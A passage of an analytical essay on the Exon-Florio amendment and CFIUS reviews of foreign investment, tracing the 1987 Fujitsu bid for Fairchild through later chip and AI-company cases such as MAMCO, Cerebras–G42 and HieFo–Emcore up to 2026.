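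Wider conditions also contributed to the amendment. The dollar had fallen after the Plaza Accord of 1985, an agreement among the leading industrial countries to weaken it, which made American companies in many industries, not only chip makers, cheaper for foreign buyers. Karim reports that Japanese investment in the United States reached $33 billion by the end of 1987, nearly three times its level five years earlier, but ranks the British and the Dutch ahead of the Japanese as investors. A scandal over the Japanese company Toshiba's part in selling sensitive manufacturing technology to the Soviet Union added to the distrust. Congress also had a trade bill to which it could add the clause. Its negotiations with the administration over that bill had begun before Fujitsu made its offer, about three years before the bill passed.

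Congress might therefore have passed some check on foreign buyers without Fairchild. But in the Fujitsu case, senior officials had looked for a legal way to stop the purchase and found none, and the amendment's final text addresses that problem.

### The law step by step

The amendment lets the president suspend or prohibit a foreign merger, acquisition or takeover, or order the buyer to sell if the deal has already closed. The president must first make two findings:

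1. Credible evidence exists that the foreign owner might take action that threatens to impair national security.
2. Other laws, apart from IEEPA, do not give the president adequate and appropriate authority to deal with the threat.

The second finding made an exception for IEEPA. Without that exception, a company could have argued that IEEPA, an emergency law, already gave the president an adequate remedy.

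A review starts when the companies or a member agency of CFIUS notifies the government of a deal. Companies do not have to give notice, but the president can act at any time on a deal that the government has not reviewed, so a buyer that does not give notice may have to sell years later. After notice, the government has 30 days to decide whether to investigate and 45 more to finish an investigation, and the president then has 15 days to act. The process can therefore take up to 90 days, compared with the almost five months that Fujitsu's bid had been open when the companies abandoned it.

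Congress left "national security" undefined. The law lists three factors that the president may consider: the domestic production needed for defence, the capacity of domestic industry to provide it, and the effect of foreign control on that capacity. The conference report called for the term to be read broadly and not limited to particular industries. That report accompanied the vetoed bill, but the second act adopted most of that bill's legislative history, according to Budget Counsel's *Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988*.

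When the Treasury wrote its regulations, lawyers and companies proposed definitions of national security, and CFIUS rejected all of them because they might restrict the president. Without a definition, people could present the economic arguments that Congress had taken out of the bill as security arguments. Exon soon urged the administration to use the law when foreign companies tried to buy "key American industries and technologies".

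The amendment did not mention CFIUS. Reagan delegated the reviews, investigations and recommendations to the committee by executive order on 27 December 1988, and added the attorney general and the budget director to its members. The president kept the power to block a deal. The Treasury, which had argued against intervening in the Fujitsu sale, continued to chair the committee and so ran the reviews, although Exon had wanted Commerce to lead them.

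### The first results, to 1990

The General Accounting Office (GAO) published the first count of cases under the new law in *Foreign Investment* (1990). By 1 February 1990 CFIUS had considered about 240 investments, nearly all of which the companies had reported voluntarily. It fully investigated six, only one of which had a Japanese buyer. Two of the six buyers withdrew during the investigation, and one of them returned with a restructured deal that CFIUS accepted. The president blocked one purchase.

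The first full investigation concerned a West German company's 1989 purchase of the last major American firm that made silicon wafers for sale to other companies. Chips are cut from these wafers. The sale reduced the American-owned share of the world wafer market from 14% to 4%. The firm was also due to supply Sematech, a research consortium that Congress had authorised in 1987 to strengthen American chip manufacturing. Even so, GAO concluded that the law gave no clear basis for blocking the sale, because nobody had credible evidence that the German buyer might act against American security. GAO added that an agency would find it awkward to accuse a company from an allied country of bad intentions, especially if the company had formally promised to behave well.

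The Institute for International Economics, citing a CFIUS official, describes the evidence standard as fairly low in practice. The wafer case suggests that it was still hard to meet when the buyer came from an allied country. Fujitsu also came from an allied country, and GAO discussed its bid alongside the wafer sale as a case that depended on guesses about the buyer's future behaviour, so the Exon-Florio amendment might not have stopped the bid.

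In another early case, CFIUS investigated a 1989 offer by the French company Matra for three divisions of Fairchild Industries, an aerospace company separate from Fairchild Semiconductor, as a White House statement of 18 August 1989 confirms (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1989). President George H. W. Bush let the Matra purchase go ahead after the company set up a system to control exports of sensitive technology. The two Fairchilds are easy to confuse, and Karim calls the chip maker that Fujitsu wanted "Fairchild Industries".

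Bush blocked only one purchase, a Chinese state-owned company's acquisition of MAMCO, a Seattle maker of metal aircraft parts. The buyer, the China National Aero-Technology Import and Export Corporation (CATIC), notified CFIUS on 6 November 1989 that it meant to buy MAMCO for about $20 million. Boeing accounted for 85% to 90% of MAMCO's business. MAMCO had no classified contracts, but some of its machinery was subject to export controls. CATIC completed the purchase on 30 November, while the review was still running. Four days later CFIUS told CATIC that a full investigation would follow, and on 19 January 1990 the committee unanimously recommended that CATIC be made to sell.

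Bush gave the order on February 1, 1990, according to GAO, or February 2, according to Karim. Officials suspected that CATIC would use MAMCO as a base for intelligence work, and they believed that CATIC had broken export rules by taking apart two General Electric engines bought in 1984. According to GAO, the case differed from earlier ones because the buyer belonged to the government of a country that was not an ally, and because classified intelligence documented the buyer's past conduct. The intelligence gave the president evidence about the buyer itself, which had been missing in the wafer case.

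GAO also found that the amendment did not cover start-ups. It applied only to takeovers of "persons engaged in interstate commerce", and the Treasury's proposed regulations did not count a new company as one. A law firm warned that this could exempt some of the most advanced technology then in development. The Pentagon also could not systematically identify the smaller firms that supplied its main contractors, so it could not track how many had come under foreign ownership.

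Companies soon used the law to resist hostile takeovers, a purpose Exon had not promoted. In April 1990, 119 members of Congress asked Bush to investigate a hostile bid by the British company BTR for Norton, a Massachusetts manufacturer of industrial ceramics. Norton had told them that its technology should not come under foreign ownership. It dropped that argument when the French company Saint-Gobain offered $90 a share, against BTR's $75. Karim calls this a misuse of the amendment and notes that nobody in Congress protested against the French buyer.

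The law was temporary at first. GAO reported that when it lapsed, CFIUS continued to accept voluntary notices under its older authority and judged them by the same criteria. Congress made the law permanent in 1991.

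## The case as a precedent for chip and AI investments, 1990 to 2026

After the order that made CATIC sell MAMCO in 1990, no president blocked another foreign purchase for 22 years. Trade friction with Japan eased as the Japanese economy weakened in the early 1990s, according to *Why the Committee on Foreign Investment in the US Has Been Getting Busier*, an article republished by the Washington think tank ITIF. When presidents began blocking purchases again, they mostly blocked buyers from China. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) lists 11 transactions that presidents had prohibited by late April 2026. Nine of the buyers were Chinese or had Chinese owners or backers, and four of the cases concerned the chip industry.

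### Three blocked chip deals, and Fairchild's choice in 2016

In December 2016 President Barack Obama stopped a Chinese fund from buying the American business of Aixtron, a German company whose equipment makes compound semiconductors. In September 2017 President Donald Trump blocked the sale of Lattice, an Oregon designer of programmable chips, to Canyon Bridge, an investment firm backed by Chinese state money. In March 2018 he stopped Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from taking over Qualcomm, because officials feared that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research and let Chinese companies take the lead in 5G mobile networks.

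Fairchild attracted another foreign bid in 2015. National Semiconductor had sold the company in 1997, and it was now an independent maker of power-regulating chips for phones and other devices. It had already agreed to sell itself to an American competitor, ON Semiconductor, for $20 a share when two Chinese companies, the state-owned China Resources Microelectronics and Hua Capital Management, offered $21.70 in early December. Fairchild asked for more, and they raised their offer to $22.

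U.S. officials were growing uneasy about another Chinese purchase, the planned $2.8 billion acquisition of Philips's lighting-components business, and that sale collapsed. Fairchild's board wanted protection against the same outcome. The Chinese bidders had promised to pay $108 million if CFIUS rejected their purchase, but Fairchild pressed for nearly $300 million, according to people familiar with the talks. The bidders refused, and the board turned them down in early 2016. It said in a regulatory filing that the fee "would not adequately justify" risking ON's offer to gain another $2 a share.

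The arithmetic supports the board's decision. Fairchild's shares had closed at $14.14 in October, before reports of a sale circulated. If the shares would have fallen back to that price after a rejected deal, and ON's offer was certain to close, the Chinese bid was worth more only if its chance of approval was above about 75%. The $108 million would have lowered that threshold a little.

Nobody knows whether CFIUS would have objected. The columnist thought Fairchild's chips were hardly the sort of technology Washington wanted to keep from foreigners, but for the board even a moderate risk of rejection outweighed a 10% higher price. Fujitsu and Schlumberger had also given up in 1987 before the government reached a decision. They faced an antitrust review with no clear end, whereas the 2016 bidders faced a process with legal deadlines, which limited the delay but did not make the result more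 predictable.

Counting presidential orders therefore understates the law's effect. In the article that ITIF republished, Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, said that companies abandon deals more often than presidents block them, and not always publicly. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2024 companies abandoned seven deals after CFIUS could not resolve its concerns or the companies refused its conditions. Presidents decided only two of the cases that CFIUS took up that year.

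### FIRRMA and stakes without control

The Exon-Florio amendment covered only purchases that gave a foreign buyer control of an American company. In 2017 a study for the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office warned that Chinese investors were buying stakes in American start-ups in AI and other fields with military uses, usually stakes too small for CFIUS to review. The warning helped persuade Congress to pass the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) in 2018.

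FIRRMA let CFIUS review some minority stakes in companies that deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. CFIUS can review such a stake of any size if it gives the investor access to nonpublic technical information, a board seat or observer role, or a part in important decisions beyond voting its shares. The rule does not cover passive investors, such as a foreign fund that buys shares with none of these rights.

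Notice is still voluntary for most deals, but FIRRMA made it compulsory for some, including a foreign government's purchase of a "substantial interest" in a company of the kinds just listed and deals involving critical technologies that need an export licence. At first, certain investments in chip making also required notice simply because of the target's industry. *Semiconductors Made CFIUS* (Bloomberg Government, 2020) described a proposal to replace that test with one based on export licences. The change ties CFIUS closely to the export rules, so a technology that those rules overlook can escape compulsory notice.

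In 1990, GAO was concerned that start-ups could escape review. FIRRMA covers many investments in young companies, but according to the Congressional Research Service, some people still argue that Chinese investments in new operations and emerging technologies may fall outside the law.

The grounds for review have also widened. In 1987 Michael Smith, the deputy trade representative, had to ask the National Security Council to treat the loss of technological leadership as a security matter, and Wilfred Corrigan feared that other Japanese buyers would follow Fujitsu. Fujitsu's opponents had no legal basis for either argument. The statute now lists American leadership in technologies that affect national security among the factors CFIUS considers. A 2022 order by President Joe Biden added supply chains and investment trends across a whole industry, and theייsecond of these resembles Corrigan's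 concern.

### Chip and AI deals from 2022 to 2026

Several of the known AI cases involve Gulf investors. In 2022, Prosperity7, a venture capital firm owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, was a lead investor in a $25 million funding round for Rain AI, a chip start-up that the OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman had also backed. CFIUS later told Prosperity7 to undo the deal, and it sold its shares, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (2023). If they were right, CFIUS forced the sale of a small investment from a country with close security ties to the United States.

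A larger Gulf investment survived. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed in 2024 to buy shares in Cerebras, a Californian maker of AI chips. The companies notified CFIUS, then made the shares non-voting and argued that non-voting shares needed no review. In September they asked to withdraw the notice. CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025) put G42's eventual stake at more than 5%. Six days after that report, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025).

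Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee criticised the clearance as one of several favours to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), pointing to G42's relationship with China. They also criticised a pilot scheme for "known investors" that the Treasury started in 2025. CFIUS describes the scheme as a fast track for investors from allies and partners, who provide detailed information about themselves before filing any deal.

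Gulf investors have since bought stakes in the leading developers of AI models. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that G42 helped to create, owns stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and that its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. Fortune (2026) reported that Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026 and later received shares in SpaceX, which merged with xAI. Outsiders cannot easily tell how CFIUS treated these stakes, because the law makes even the existence of a filing confidential. CFIUS may have approved them, with or without conditions, or the investors may have had no rights that would trigger a review.

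Japanese buyers have fared better than Fujitsu did. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to buy Ampere Computing, an American designer of processors for data centres and AI, for $6.5 billion. SoftBank's law firm, Morrison Foerster (2025), listed CFIUS approval among the conditions. SoftBank's *Completion of Acquisition of Ampere Computing Holdings LLC* (2025) records that the purchase of the whole company closed on 25 November, so CFIUS had presumably cleared it.

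Nippon Steel had a harder time buying U.S. Steel. Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025, making Nippon the only Japanese buyer on the list of 11. Trump then reopened the review and reversed the order after an agreement gave the American government certain rights in U.S. Steel.

The newest order on the list concerned a much smaller deal. In April 2024 HieFo, a Delaware company controlled by a Chinese citizen, bought the chip business of Emcore, a New Jersey company. The business made chips from indium phosphide, a compound used in lasers for fibre-optic links. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Blocks HieFo Chip Deal With Emcore, Citing Security* (2026) gives the price as $2.92 million. Emcore called the business "non-core" and "discontinued", according to Mondaq's *President Trump Orders HieFo Corporation to Divest EMCORE Corporation Chip and Wafer Fabrication Assets*.

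HieFo notified CFIUS only after the committee's staff had found the deal. On 2 January 2026 Trump gave HieFo 180 days to sell the Emcore assets, subject to any extension by CFIUS. The White House's *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation* contains the same two findings that Congress required in 1988, including the exception for IEEPA. In the Treasury Department's *Statement on the President's Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests*, officials warned that HieFo might gain Emcore's know-how and might divert the chips from American customers.

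The government is also extending its controls to American investment abroad. The Treasury Department's proposed *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) would ban some American investments in foreign technology companies and require notice of others. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* dates the proposal to 22 October.

### How writers use the Fujitsu case

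Writers cite the Fairchild bid for different purposes. Bloomberg Government presents it both as the direct cause of CFIUS's power and as evidence that chips have long been a security matter. The first claim is roughly right, although the bid was not the only cause. The second needs qualification because, although officials in 1987 treated chips as a security matter, no agency ever found that Fujitsu's purchase would do harm.

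The New York Sun also used the Fairchild case to explain where the law came from, during the controversy over a UAE company's plan to run operations at six American ports. That controversy led Congress to pass another CFIUS law in 2007. Karim instead used the Fairchild case to warn of the risk of a trade war.

Other writers leave Fairchild out. Both the article that ITIF republished and the Congressional Research Service trace the 1988 law to Japanese purchases of military suppliers in general. The law firm Linklaters, advising investors on the lessons of the HieFo order, cited Aixtron, Lattice and the Chinese bid for Magnachip, which the parties abandoned in 2021 after CFIUS objected. These cases are much more useful guides for a Chinese investor than a Japanese case that predates the law. None of these works, including the ones that name Fairchild, applies the Fujitsu case to an AI company.

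The case is not a legal precedent, because Fujitsu withdrew before any ruling and the law has since changed. CFIUS does not treat even its recent decisions as precedents. The Treasury Department wrote that the HieFo result reflected only that transaction and implied no general position on a country or an industry. Linklaters nevertheless saw a longstanding pattern of decisions against Chinese chip investments, and the list of presidential orders supports this.

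### Testing the analogy

The economist Theodore Moran proposed a way of judging such deals that does not depend on precedent. In his framework, a foreign buyer can threaten security by withholding something the country needs, passing on expertise that an adversary could use, or using its position inside the company for sabotage or spying. The first two dangers are serious only if few other companies can supply the same product or knowledge, because otherwise a hostile owner gains little.

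In the Fairchild case, denial of supply was a real danger in one market, the ECL chips that Cray needed. Leakage of technology was a weaker concern, since Fujitsu already led in manufacturing. Sabotage was conceivable, given how much of Fairchild's output went into defence equipment, but the bid's opponents did not build their case on it. Under Moran's test, a binding promise to supply Cray was therefore easier to justify than a ban. CFIUS can now demand such promises, and in 2024 it attached conditions to 25 of the 209 full notices it received.

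The same test gives a different result for G42 and Cerebras. A small shareholder without voting rights cannot order Cerebras to refuse American customers, who can also buy from Nvidia. Sabotage through such a stake is hard to imagine. Leakage is the serious concern, because critics feared that American AI technology could reach China through the UAE. But Cerebras was also building data centres for G42, so G42 would have had access to the technology without owning any shares. Export controls address that risk more directly than a limit on G42's shareholding.

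For a developer of AI models, leakage and spying would matter more than supply. A rival that copied a trained model would get much of what the developer had spent billions to create, and many customers entrust these companies with confidential material. A foreign fund poses little of this risk if it has no access to the company's systems, but could pose much more if it has a board seat and receives technical briefings. The size of MGX's stakes therefore matters less than the rights that come with them.

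The cases also differ in the buyer's country, the condition of the target and the degree of control.

| Buyer and target | Buyer's origin | Stake | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu and Fairchild, 1986–87 | Japan | 80% | Loss-making chip maker | Companies withdrew |
| China Resources, Hua and Fairchild, 2015–16 | China | Whole company | Chip maker with an American offer | Board refused |
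| Prosperity7 and Rain AI, 2022–23 | Saudi Arabia | Part of a $25 million round | AI chip start-up | Reported forced sale |
| HieFo and Emcore, 2024–26 | Chinese owner, US company | Whole business line | Discontinued chip line | President ordered a sale |
| G42 and Cerebras, 2024–25 | UAE | Over 5%, non-voting | AI chip maker | Cleared, according to Cerebras |
| SoftBank and Ampere, 2025 | Japan | Whole company | Processor designer | Completed |
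| MGX and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, to 2026 | UAE | Minority stakes | Leading AI developers | CFIUS treatment unknown |

Seven cases are too few to prove much, particularly when most of CFIUS's work is secret, but the buyer's ties to China seem to have mattered more than the size of the deal. SoftBank could buy a chip company for $6.5 billion, while HieFo could not keep a business it had bought for less than $3 million. Bloomberg Government noted that CFIUS had reportedly cleared the German company Infineon's $8.7 billion purchase of the American chip maker Cypress. CFIUS still scrutinizes buyers from allied countries, as it did Nippon Steel, and Japan is not among the four close allies whose investors may be exempt from some of the rules. The Gulf states are harder to classify because they are security partners of the United States that also do business with China, which may explain why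 Rain and Cerebras had different outcomes.

Because Fairchild was failing, officials had to weigh the danger of foreign ownership against the danger that the company would close. The Emcore case raised the same problem on a smaller scale, and the government ordered the sale anyway. A leading AI developer is in a different position. Anthropic raised $65 billion in the round that MGX joined, so rejecting one foreign investor would probably have changed who owned some of the shares, and perhaps their price, but not whether the company survived.

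The Fujitsu case is least useful for judging influence without ownership. Fujitsu would have owned 80% of Fairchild and clearly could have directed the company. G42's shares in Cerebras were changed to non-voting ones, which gave it no such power, but it supplied more than 80% of Cerebras's revenue. A customer that important can influence which products a company develops and where it builds, and changing the shares did not reduce that influence.
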